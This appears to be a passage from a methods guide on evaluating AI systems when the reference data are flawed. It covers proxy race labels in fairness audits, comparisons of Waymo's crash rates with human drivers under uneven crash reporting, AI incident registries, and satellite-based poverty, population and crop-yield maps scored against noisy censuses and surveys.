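A person's group label can also be wrong. US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except for mortgages, so regulators checking for discrimination have inferred it from surnames and addresses. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of this method that also uses first names. Their data cover 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering.

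The 73.9% accuracy that the paper reports for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. Of the 433,825 voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as white. An audit that uses these labels to compare Black and white voters therefore counts about a third of Black voters as white.

Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age group and gender, then compared racial groups. By stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mislabelling alone would shrink this gap to $1.71, because each labelled group includes people of other races. Compared with voters who are actually white, people labelled Black have an average premium $2.08 higher, and people labelled white have one $0.37 higher.

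With the inferred labels, however, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. The method relies partly on address, so it is best at recognising Black people who live in mostly Black areas, where premiums seem to be higher. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the inferred labels made the gap slightly smaller.

| Premium above white voters, per month | Stated race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
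| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |

After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74). Premiums in this study varied only by postcode, age and gender, so errors linked to address probably matter more here than they would with individual prices. Even so, an auditor can't assume that inferred labels give a cautious estimate of the gap.

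Sometimes race and sex labels are missing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that compare several methods of reducing unfairness and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The rerun also drew a different sample of the data, which raises the second figure.

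Tomar hid the labels only while training and adjusting the models and always used complete labels to score them. An auditor who lacks group labels for the people in the test has a harder problem. Research that Xin and colleagues cite shows that an auditor using inferred labels can generally calculate only a range for the gap between groups. Asking a random sample of the people in the test their race would show how often the inferred labels are wrong and whether the errors are related to the system's scores.

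## Comparing safety when incidents are underreported

To compare the safety of an AI system with that of people, an evaluator usually divides a count of harmful events by an amount of activity, such as crashes by miles driven. The count depends on which events are recorded, and the activity has to come from similar places and conditions for the AI system and for people. Driverless cars are the best case to study because US operators have had to report their crashes to the federal government since 2021, and the robotaxi company Waymo also publishes its mileage.

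### Two different records

Operators report crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the order covered any physical contact that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage or injury. Waymo says that 41% of the collisions it reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

Drivers have much higher reporting thresholds, which vary by state. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) gives the thresholds as $1,000 in damage in California, $300 in damage in Arizona, and a vehicle that needs towing in Pennsylvania. Drivers also fail to report many crashes that meet the threshold. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about roughly 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes, so the police record has a sensitivity of about 40% for damage-only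 crashes and 68% for injury crashes.

Comparing crashes per mile without allowing for differences in reporting is misleading. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, lists 372 public-road crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 per million miles, which looks 83% higher than the 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. When the researchers kept only the crashes that an ordinary person might have reported to the police, 64 remained, and Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

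### Four ways to align the records

The evaluator can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the count for human drivers. If police record 40% of damage-only crashes, each recorded crash represents 2.5 actual ones. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a record with no false entries. It assumes that the reporting rate is right for the place and year, and that the unreported human crashes are about as minor as the extra ones that operators report.

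Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, applied two published estimates of underreporting to US crashes in 2022, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. One estimate is NHTSA's, which draws on a phone survey, insurance records and other sources. The other is from a study that recorded volunteers' driving and concluded that 84% of reportable damage-only crashes were never reported to the police. The table compares the results with Waymo's 7.4 reported crashes per million miles. The human figures are national, so the last column only illustrates the effect of the correction.

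| Damage-only crashes assumed unreported | Human crash rate per million miles | Waymo's 7.4 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.1 | 82% higher |
| 60% | 8.9 | 17% lower |
| 84% | 19.8 | 62% lower |

Raising the unreported share from 60% to 84% more than doubles the estimated human crash rate, because each recorded damage-only crash then represents 6.25 crashes instead of 2.5. Both estimates are weak, because the phone survey set no minimum level of damage and is more than a decade old, and the recording study relied on volunteers to say whether the police had filed a report.

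Comparing only severe outcomes, such as crashes that set off an airbag or seriously injured someone, avoids most of this guesswork. This assumes that police records are nearly complete for these crashes, but the evidence is mixed. By NHTSA's estimates, police reports omit 6% of seriously injured people and 27% of moderately injured ones. But San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records and found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries. The department counted anyone who visited a trauma centre as severely injured, so its figure probably includes milder cases. If severe crashes are missing from the human drivers' records but not from the operators', the comparison understates the driverless cars' relative safety.

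Severe crashes are also rare. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that a fleet with half the human rate of serious-injury crashes would need to drive about 240 million miles to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For fatal crashes, it would need about 1.45 billion.

Alternatively, reviewers can read the account of each driverless crash and judge whether a person would have reported it. This adjusts the operators' record rather than the human one. It assumes that the accounts contain enough detail and that the reviewers know which crashes people actually report.

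Finally, the evaluator can use a source that covers both sides in the same way, such as liability claims. Swiss Re, an insurance company, worked with Waymo to compare these claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The evaluator has to assume that someone hit by a robotaxi is about as likely to claim as someone hit by a private car. People may claim more readily against a large company, which would make Waymo look worse, or the company may settle small cases itself, which would make it look better.

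Cameras and sensors in ordinary cars could also provide crash data, but they catch so many minor events that the threshold for counting a crash matters even more. One study of mostly ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco found 64.9 crashes per million miles, 11 times the police-reported rate for the county. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the study's definition of a crash was unclear.

### The insurance institute's study

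Teoh and colleagues chose to judge each account. They started with all operators' federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving and a usable account | 736 |
| Crashes a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 (22%) |
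| Of these, crashes of Waymo cars | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver | 64 |

The three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They coded a crash as reportable if an airbag went off, and usually as unreportable if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They coded 80 crashes as "yes" and 79 as "maybe", and counted both, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars.

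Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The main result does not depend much on borderline judgments. If the researchers had counted only the definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, the researchers would have had to judge 203 of the 372 driverless crashes reportable (55%), instead of 64 (17%).

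Teoh and colleagues' check on the coding is less reassuring than they suggest. The federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". Because 577 crashes were coded "no", these shares add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, yet they conclude that the true level of police reporting may be lower than they estimated. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 would have involved the police, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human one. However, police involvement does not always lead to a police report, and a robotaxi blocking a street may attract officers when a private car would not.

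Teoh and colleagues list other limits:

- The accounts often lack detail, and operators had redacted parts of nearly all of them.
- The human mileage for some cities changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error.
- Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, which has nobody inside to injure.
- The results apply only to Waymo in the places it then served, because no other operator publishes enough mileage.
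- A lower crash rate than human drivers, who include drunk and distracted ones, doesn't make a system "safe".

They also call the method unsustainable as the number of crash reports grows. Language models could read the reports instead, but they would be working from the same incomplete accounts.

### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's staff publish a regularly updated comparison. The version covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 reports three main outcomes, all on surface streets.

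| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Correction for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 32% assumed unreported |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | None |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | None |

The correction affects only the first row. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate. Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting injury results both with and without the correction.

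Empty cars probably explain only part of Waymo's reduction in injuries. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large.

In June 2025, Waymo stopped displaying results for police-reported crashes, though it kept them in a downloadable file. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that California's police data systematically leave out damage-only crashes. State law requires police agencies to send injury crashes to the state database but not damage-only crashes, and some agencies send few or no damage-only reports. In the tables by Scanlon and colleagues, 68% of the crashed vehicles in San Francisco's police record were in injury crashes, compared with 30% nationally. This difference probably reflects missing damage-only crashes, although San Francisco's streets may also be more dangerous for people on foot.

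Evaluators should be wary when a company removes a measure of its own performance, but here the missing crashes make human drivers look safer compared with Waymo. The IIHS study also used California's records, so it may understate Waymo's advantage there.

### Matching the miles

The miles in the denominator can matter as much as the missing crashes. For San Francisco, the IIHS study has 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's comparison has 6.71. Scanlon and colleagues' figures show roughly how the gap arises:

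- **1.27:** the IIHS rate for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland.
- **3.98:** the rate for San Francisco County in 2022, counting only passenger vehicles.
- **5.82:** the same rate after correcting for unreported injury crashes.
- **6.71:** Waymo's current figure, which also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

Changing the area and narrowing the choice of vehicles together triple the rate, while correcting for underreporting raises it by less than half. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the county, so the county figure is the better match. Teoh and colleagues used the larger area because official mileage is published for it, and they acknowledge the mismatch.

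Combining cities can also distort a comparison if most of the human miles are in one city and most of the driverless miles are in another. In the IIHS study, weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

A more basic mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. An operator counts how often its own cars crash, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash figure makes human drivers look 44% safer than they were. Scanlon and colleagues found five earlier publications that made this error.

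### The new federal threshold

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. Operators must still report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must report other crashes if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

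The rule therefore treats minor crashes differently depending on who hit whom. If a driverless car scratches a parked van, the crash must be reported, but if a van scratches the driverless car, it doesn't have to be. No records of human drivers' crashes make this distinction, so in September 2025 Waymo announced that it would drop its comparison of crashes with any amount of damage, which it already considered its least trustworthy.

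The rule change also means that crash figures from before and after it can't be compared directly. In the IIHS data, the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 68 of 736 crashes, or 9%. If the new rule had excluded 300 of the crashes in which another vehicle hit the driverless car, that share would have risen to 16% and the total would have fallen by 41%, with no change in how the cars drove.

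The new reporting threshold is closer to the one for drivers, but the records still differ. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes this to the penalties operators risk if they don't report, and to sensors so expensive that a light impact can cause more than $1,000 of damage.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

Researchers can't calculate crash rates for operators that don't publish mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the share of each crash type among driverless and human crashes. If 10% of human crashes and 4% of driverless ones involve a single vehicle, the driverless share is 0.4 times the human share, whatever the mileage. But this ratio doesn't show whether driverless cars have fewer single-vehicle crashes or more crashes of other types.

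Reporting thresholds still matter because minor and serious crashes involve different mixes of crash types. Jang defined reportable crashes in two ways. One definition requires a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other covers crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. The IIHS study used the same test, but Jang had a language model apply it using written rules. Jang counted a difference only if it appeared under both definitions, including stricter and looser versions of each.

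For 2021 to 2024, two differences passed this test. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The first result is less certain because federal reports have no field for checking how the model coded these crashes.

Other differences depended on which crashes counted as reportable. Reversing crashes seemed 10.3 times as common among driverless cars when any tow made a crash reportable, but none were left when only a tow of the other vehicle counted. Operators often tow a car that can't continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the federal data from 2021 to 2026, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

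Jang also found that filtering for crashes with no driver selected Waymo almost exclusively. Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise, which ended driverless service in 2023, entered a remote operator. For 2021 to 2024, the filter would keep 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

The operators' accounts introduce a further problem. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the language model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to how operators describe their own crashes, and used the recorded contact points for that part of the analysis. The model also marked 18% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment as not reportable because the accounts did not mention the airbag. The IIHS researchers avoided this error by checking the airbag field.

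### Where the methods agree

Every method that calculates a rate shows that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, but by different amounts. A 2024 comparison by Waymo's staff over 7.1 million miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. IIHS found a 68% reduction, and the insurance study found reductions of 88% and 92%. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction and Waymo found 82%. These match closely partly by chance, because Waymo's rates for both driverless cars and human drivers are more than double those of IIHS.

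The methods also give similar results for the types of crash. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower than human drivers', and its overall crash rate was 68% lower. Single-vehicle crashes' share of its total was therefore about 0.47 times the human share, which is within Jang's range. In the study's two-car rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Jang's ratio for all operators is 0.12. The ratio among human drivers is always 1, because each such crash has one striking car and one struck car. Both ratios would make the driverless cars look safer than they are if they brake abruptly and cause others to hit them.

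This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because IIHS, Waymo and Jang all use operators' federal reports, and the studies that calculate rates all use Waymo's mileage. A crash that an operator never reported would be missing from all three. In 2024, for example, Cruise accepted a consent order from NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. Insurance claims are the best independent check, because they come from the people who were hit.

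Even with no correction for unreported human crashes, Waymo's injury rate would match the human rate only if the company had left about three-quarters of its own injury crashes out of its reports. The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Even if Waymo's rate of fatal crashes were a tenth of the human rate, its cars would need to drive about 340 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

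### Registries of AI incidents

Public registries of AI incidents cover everything from wrongful arrests to dangerous medical advice. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on news stories that people submit. Most reports to such registries are voluntary, and the registries have no common threshold for what counts as an incident and no measure of how often people use the systems.

The federal crash reports are far stronger on two of these points because they are compulsory and have a written threshold. However, they can be used to calculate a crash rate only for operators that publish their mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes them as an early-warning tool for finding defects and says they were not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency declined to add mileage to the reports because it would increase the burden on companies.

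A rising incident count can have many explanations if we don't know how much AI was used or whether the reporting rate changed. For example, a registry might list 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next. If use of AI tripled and the share of incidents reported rose from 1% to 2%, there were 10,000 incidents in both years and the risk per use fell by two-thirds. But the registry would list the same counts if use and the reporting rate had stayed the same and the risk per use had doubled.

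Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies' safety. The company with the most entries may have the most dangerous product, the most customers, the most press attention or the most open disclosure policy. A company with no entries may have had no incidents, or only ones that nobody noticed. Comparing the mix of incident types is unreliable too, because journalists are more likely to cover a death than a thousand billing errors.

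One well-documented incident proves that a type of failure can happen, and an evaluator can turn it into a test for other systems. After removing duplicates and false reports, the evaluator can treat the registry's count as the minimum number of incidents. To set a maximum, the evaluator has to justify a lowest plausible reporting rate. If at least 2% of incidents reach the registry, 200 entries mean at most 10,000 incidents. Capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two registries, could in theory estimate the reporting rate, but registries that collect the same news stories will share too many entries, making the estimate too high.

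An evaluator who needs an incident rate has to start with a single deployment, where the operator can log every event above a written threshold and the number of times people used the system. The evaluator can then compare the system's results with those of people doing the same work, provided someone logs the people's errors by the same rule.

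## Scoring maps of population, poverty and harvests against estimated figures

In much of the world, nobody has counted how many people live in a given village, or measured how poor they are or how much they harvest. Researchers therefore train models to estimate these things from satellite images and mobile phone records. They test the models against censuses, official projections and household surveys, which are themselves estimates.

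### How researchers make and test the maps

Developers train a wealth model on surveyed villages. The model learns to predict the survey's wealth figure for each village from a satellite image showing roofs, roads, fields or night-time lights, and sometimes from phone data such as how many calls people make and how far they travel. The developers hold back some villages and score the model on them, often with r², the square of the correlation between the predictions and the recorded figures. An r² of 0.50 means that the predictions account for half of the variation in the recorded figures.

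*Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (Burke, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020) reviews these models and the data behind them. In half of African countries, at least 6.5 years pass between national surveys of living standards, and poorer and less democratic countries hold fewer of them. A survey typically interviews 10 to 20 households per village, some of whom misreport what they own. To protect households' privacy, the survey's publishers shift each village's published coordinates by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, so the model may receive an image of the wrong place.

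Official farm statistics can be worse, because agricultural officers often estimate harvests by eye or from a desk. In Ethiopia, Malawi and Nigeria, official maize yields were higher than those in household surveys, and the correlation between the two was at most 0.39.

Developers make most population maps by using satellite data to divide each district's census total among grid cells, usually 100 m or 1 km across. They rarely have real counts for the cells, so they can check the map only against counts for larger areas. Burke and colleagues compared three widely used grids, WorldPop, GHSL and LandScan. At 1 km, the correlations between them were 0.62 to 0.78 worldwide but averaged only 0.45 across 47 African countries. At 100 km, the correlations were close to 1, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all three grids rely on census totals.

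Some newer population models are trained on counts from small surveyed areas instead of district totals. WorldPop's *New Ways to Count Populations When the Census Falls Short* (2026) presents research that combines such counts with satellite images and statistical models to estimate populations where census data are missing.

### What random error does to r²

Suppose that each recorded figure is the true value plus a purely random error, unrelated to both the true value and the model's prediction. On average, the errors leave the covariance between predictions and recorded figures unchanged, but they increase the variance of the recorded figures. Because r² is the squared covariance divided by both variances, it shrinks in proportion:

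Apparent r² = true r² × reliability

As with the earnings data, reliability is the share of the variation in the survey figures that is real. If a map has an apparent r² of 0.50 and the survey's reliability is 0.67, the map's true r² is about 0.75. A perfect map would score only 0.67 against the same survey.

Reliability depends partly on how many households the survey interviews in each village. If the variance in wealth between households in the same village is five times the variance between village averages, the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 5/10), or 0.67, with 10 households per village and 1 ÷ (1 + 5/20), or 0.80, with 20. A map that scored 0.50 against the first survey would score 0.60 against the second, so scores from surveys that interview different numbers of households per village are not comparable.

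Comparing two independent measurements of the same quantity can also show how reliable they are. If the errors in both are random and equally large, the correlation between them equals the reliability of each. Under these assumptions, a perfect map of Ethiopian maize yields would have an r² of about 0.39 against either the official figures or the survey. However, the official figures are too high on average, so their errors are not purely random.

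### Damaging the data on purpose

Burke and colleagues tested the effect of survey errors on training separately from their effect on scoring. Using wealth data for about 4,000 African villages, they trained models to predict wealth from night-time lights. They moved the villages' coordinates in one experiment, calculated village averages from fewer households in another, and added random errors to the wealth figures in a third. They scored each model twice, once on held-back villages whose data had been altered in the same way and once on held-back villages whose data had not.

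As the damage increased, the models' scores fell on damaged villages but barely changed on undamaged ones. The models had learned almost as much from the damaged data, but their scores on damaged villages no longer reflected this.

The added errors were all random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when errors follow a pattern. Even before errors were added, the data contained the survey's original errors, including the shifted coordinates, so the scores against that data were probably too low as well. Three of the four researchers co-founded AtlasAI, a company that uses machine learning to measure economic outcomes in poorer countries, so they have an interest in showing that such models are more accurate than their scores suggest.

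### Maize in Uganda

An experiment on small farms in eastern Uganda is the best real example because the researchers measured the same harvests in several ways. For *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground*, Lobell, Azzari and colleagues (2019) asked farmers how much maize they had harvested. On 463 plots, field teams also harvested and weighed the maize in an 8 m square, a method called crop cutting. They harvested all of the maize on 211 of these plots, which is expensive but is the best available measure of the true yield. The researchers then estimated yields from satellite measurements of how green the crops were.

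| Comparison on maize-only plots of at least 0.1 hectares | r² |
|---|---|
| Satellite and crop cuts | about 0.25 |
| Satellite and full harvests | 0.55 |
| Crop cuts and full harvests | 0.47 |

An evaluator who had only the crop cuts would have concluded that the satellite method was poor. The reliability rule explains nearly all of the difference, since 0.55 × 0.47 is 0.26. A satellite model trained on the crop cuts had an r² of 0.54 against full harvests, about the same as one trained on the full harvests.

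The evidence that satellites are more accurate than crop cuts is weaker. Only 124 of the plots grew maize alone, the teams fully harvested about half of those, and the comparison leaves out the smallest plots. With 50 fields, the 95% interval for an r² of 0.55 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71. Removing one field with a very high yield lowered the satellite's r² to 0.43. That is still well above 0.25, so the conclusion that crop cuts understated the satellite's accuracy is better supported.

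Errors that are the same everywhere also don't lower an r². Lobell and colleagues tried another method that used simulated crop growth instead of local measurements. Its estimates had an r² of 0.54 against full harvests but were too high by roughly 1 tonne per hectare, when the average yield was below 1 tonne. Such a map could help to find the least productive fields, but a food supply forecast based on it would be more than twice the real harvest.

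### Two remedies

Burke and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of very accurate measurements for testing only, and training on the larger, noisier data. Like any validation sample, the small set works only if its measurements come from a representative range of places. How small it can be depends on the claim. With 200 fully harvested fields instead of 50, the interval around an r² of 0.55 would narrow to about 0.45–0.64.

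If nobody can afford better measurements, the evaluator can compare both the model's estimates and the record with a third variable that should be related to the truth, such as fertilizer use for maize yields. Random errors weaken correlations, so the noisier measure should correlate less with the third variable. In Uganda, the satellite estimates and the crop cuts correlated about equally with fertilizer use and soil quality, which suggests that they were about equally accurate.

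This result can be used to score both measures. If their errors are unrelated, the r² between them is the product of their r² values against the truth. When the two are equally accurate and the r² between them is 0.25, each must have a true r² of about 0.50. Their r² values against full harvests were 0.55 and 0.47, so here the third variable led to nearly the right answer without a full harvest.

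The method fails if the third variable affects the model's predictions directly. Fertilizer makes leaves greener even if the extra growth never becomes grain, so using it as the third variable could make a satellite estimate of harvests look more accurate than it is. If a wealth model uses roads to predict which villages are rich, the correlation between its predictions and road-building is not evidence of accuracy.

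Equal correlations also don't guarantee that a map gives the right size of effect. Fertilizer use was associated with an extra 0.98 tonnes per hectare in the full harvests, compared with 0.35 in the crop cuts and 0.26 to 0.34 in the satellite estimates. The 0.98 figure comes from only 51 plots, so chance may explain part of the gap. But a model's predictions usually vary less than real yields do, which tends to shrink differences between groups of farms.

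### When errors follow place or income

The reliability rule no longer applies if the record's errors have a pattern. The Ugandan farmers reported an average yield of 1.83 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.68 from the full harvests, and their reports had almost no correlation with the crop cuts (0.04). Of the 11 farmers who reported more than 5 tonnes per hectare, 8 had plots smaller than 0.05 hectares. A researcher who trusted the reports would conclude that tiny plots are far more productive than larger ones, but the harvested maize shows a much weaker relationship between plot size and yield. An accurate model tested against the reports would be penalized most on the smallest plots.

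Income can create a similar pattern. If rich households hide some of what they own, the survey makes rich and poor districts look more alike than they are, and a map that shows the real gap appears to exaggerate it.

As with yes-or-no labels, errors are most misleading when the map and the official records share them. For example, a census might miss remote hamlets whose houses a satellite model also fails to detect. Suppose that the true figures have a variance of 1, and that the map and the census both add identical errors with a variance of 0.3. The map and the census then agree perfectly, so the apparent r² is 1, but the map's r² against the true figures is only 0.77. The census's reliability is also 0.77, and dividing by it to correct for the census's errors gives an impossible r² of 1.3. If the errors overlapped less, the corrected r² could be well below 1 and still too high, so the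 evaluator would have no warning.

### The dispute over rural population

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) looked for population counts that don't come from a census. When a country builds a large dam, the authorities have to move people out of the area that the reservoir will flood, and usually count them first. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, the researchers used these counts to test five population grids at 307 reservoirs in 35 countries:

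1. They took the outline of each reservoir, usually drawn from satellite images.
2. They chose the grid for a year five to nine years before the dam's completion, when most residents would still have been there.
3. They added up the people whom the grid placed inside the outline.
4. They raised the total by 23%, because the outlines were on average 18.8% smaller than the reservoirs' reported areas.
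5. They compared the result with the number of people whom the authorities reported moving.

All five grids underestimated the number of people in the reservoir areas, by 53% for WorldPop, 65% for GWP, 67% for GRUMP, 68% for LandScan and 84% for GHS-POP. The results were very similar without China, which had 203 of the 307 sites. Because all five grids fell short, Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspected the censuses behind them, and asked whether estimates of the world's population might miss a significant number of people.

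Uhl, Thomson and colleagues reject that conclusion in their reply to the study. Their network includes producers of the grids, so they are defending their own work, but they also know how the grids are made. They mainly argue that the grids put people in the wrong place rather than leave them out. The grids treat lakes as unchanging, so a grid for 2000 may show a valley that flooded in 2008 as already under water and place its residents on the surrounding land. The building data also omit houses that no longer exist. Uhl and colleagues estimate that reservoirs lead the grids to misplace less than 2% of the world's rural population.

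A population map can have the right total for a district and still be badly wrong within it. For example, an invented district of 500 km² has 50,000 people, 10,000 of whom live in a 50 km² river valley. A grid that spreads the census total evenly puts only 5,000 people in the valley, a shortfall of 50%, and places the other 5,000 in the surrounding hills.

Uhl and colleagues are less convincing when they object that the displaced people make up less than 0.05% of the world's population, because a random sample of that size would be ample. The problem is how the sites got into the sample. All of them are places that a country chose to flood, two-thirds are in one country, and only about 4% of the dams in the register that the researchers used have a resettlement figure.

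WorldPop adds that the differences between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends 5 km beyond the reservoirs. This wider comparison measures only how well the grids agree with one another, because the dam authorities' counts cover only the flooded land. Grids that divide up similar census totals would agree at that scale even if the census had missed half the people.

The study's results don't settle the cause. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010. Láng-Ritter and colleagues attribute improvements over time to better censuses and satellite data. But the sites tested for 2010 flooded only from about 2015 onwards, so they were also less likely to appear as lakes in the water maps.

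On 24 November 2026, the researchers added a note to Aalto University's press release, *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*. They wrote that their study doesn't estimate the effect on the world total, and that a census may have counted people whom the grids put in the wrong place. They withdrew the broadest reading of the study but not its finding of local shortfalls.

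### How to judge a replacement truth

The resettlement counts are a useful test of what to ask before replacing an official record with another source.

| Question | Resettlement counts |
|---|---|
| Is the source independent of the record and the model? | Yes, the dam authorities did not use the census |
| Does it measure the same place at the same time? | Roughly, after adjusting the outlines and guessing the year |
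| Do its cases represent those that the claim is about? | No, the sites are valleys that countries later flooded |
| How large are its own errors? | Unknown |

The counts could be too low or too high. Authorities may report too few people to play down the harm a dam does, which would make the grids' real shortfall larger than measured. Families who expect compensation may have a reason to register extra members, which would make it smaller.

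The counts support only the claim that the grids put far too few people in valleys that later became reservoirs. This error matters when estimating how many people a flood or a new dam would affect, because the estimate depends on a few cells. It matters much less to a health ministry that adds up the cells in each district. Because the counts cover only small areas in valleys that were later flooded, they don't show that the grids miss half of all rural people.

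A simulated population avoids some of these problems because the evaluator knows how many people live in every cell. Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022) tested a WorldPop grid by simulation in urban Namibia in *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* The quality of such a test depends on its assumptions about where people live.

### Old and incomplete censuses

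A population grid can place people correctly and still have the wrong total if the census behind it was wrong. Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite an estimate that Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population. If it did, a model that estimated every district correctly would appear to overestimate the total population by a third. A model trained on the census would reproduce the undercount and score better.

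If a census misses the same share of people everywhere, r² doesn't change and a single correction fixes the totals. But suppose it misses 10% of people in a town and 40% in a rural district, each with 100,000 residents. The census shows 90,000 and 60,000. A government that divides a budget by these figures gives the town 60% of the money instead of half, and a model that correctly shows two equal populations looks wrong.

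A census also goes out of date. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) compared household wealth in successive censuses about a decade apart. They used R², the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for perfect predictions and below zero for predictions worse than giving every place the average. Between the earlier and later censuses, R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique.

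An evaluator who scored a perfect 2017 map of Mozambique against the 2007 census would probably have called it useless. Part of the gap between map and census may come from a general change in wealth, which lowers R² even if the ranking of places stays the same, so the evaluator should also report a rank correlation. Zheng and colleagues' model, trained on past data, improved quickly after they retrained it with labels for 5% of places in the new year. A small current survey can therefore be more useful than a complete old census, for testing as well as training.

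A new census can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose officials project a district's population at 120,000, and the next census counts 100,000. Model A, which learned from the projections, may score better than model B, which estimates population from buildings, until both are scored against the census.

| | Estimate | Error against the projection | Error against the new census |
|---|---|---|---|
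| Model A | 118,000 | −2% | +18% |
| Model B | 104,000 | −13% | +4% |

Model B now seems much better, but the new census may have its own undercount. If it missed 15% of residents, the true population is about 118,000 and model A was right. Statistical agencies often estimate the undercount with a form of capture–recapture, surveying some areas again soon after a census and checking how many people appear in both counts. Before scoring a model against a census, the evaluator should find out whether the published total already corrects for the undercount and whether the correction varies by district.

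### Judging poverty maps by the decisions they support

An average score such as r² is a poor guide to whether a poverty map would send aid to the right places. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the poorest areas a map identifies when a programme can afford to help a fixed share of areas. They used satellite data and 2013 phone records to rank Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative areas, and compared the ranking with an index of household assets from the 2012 census.

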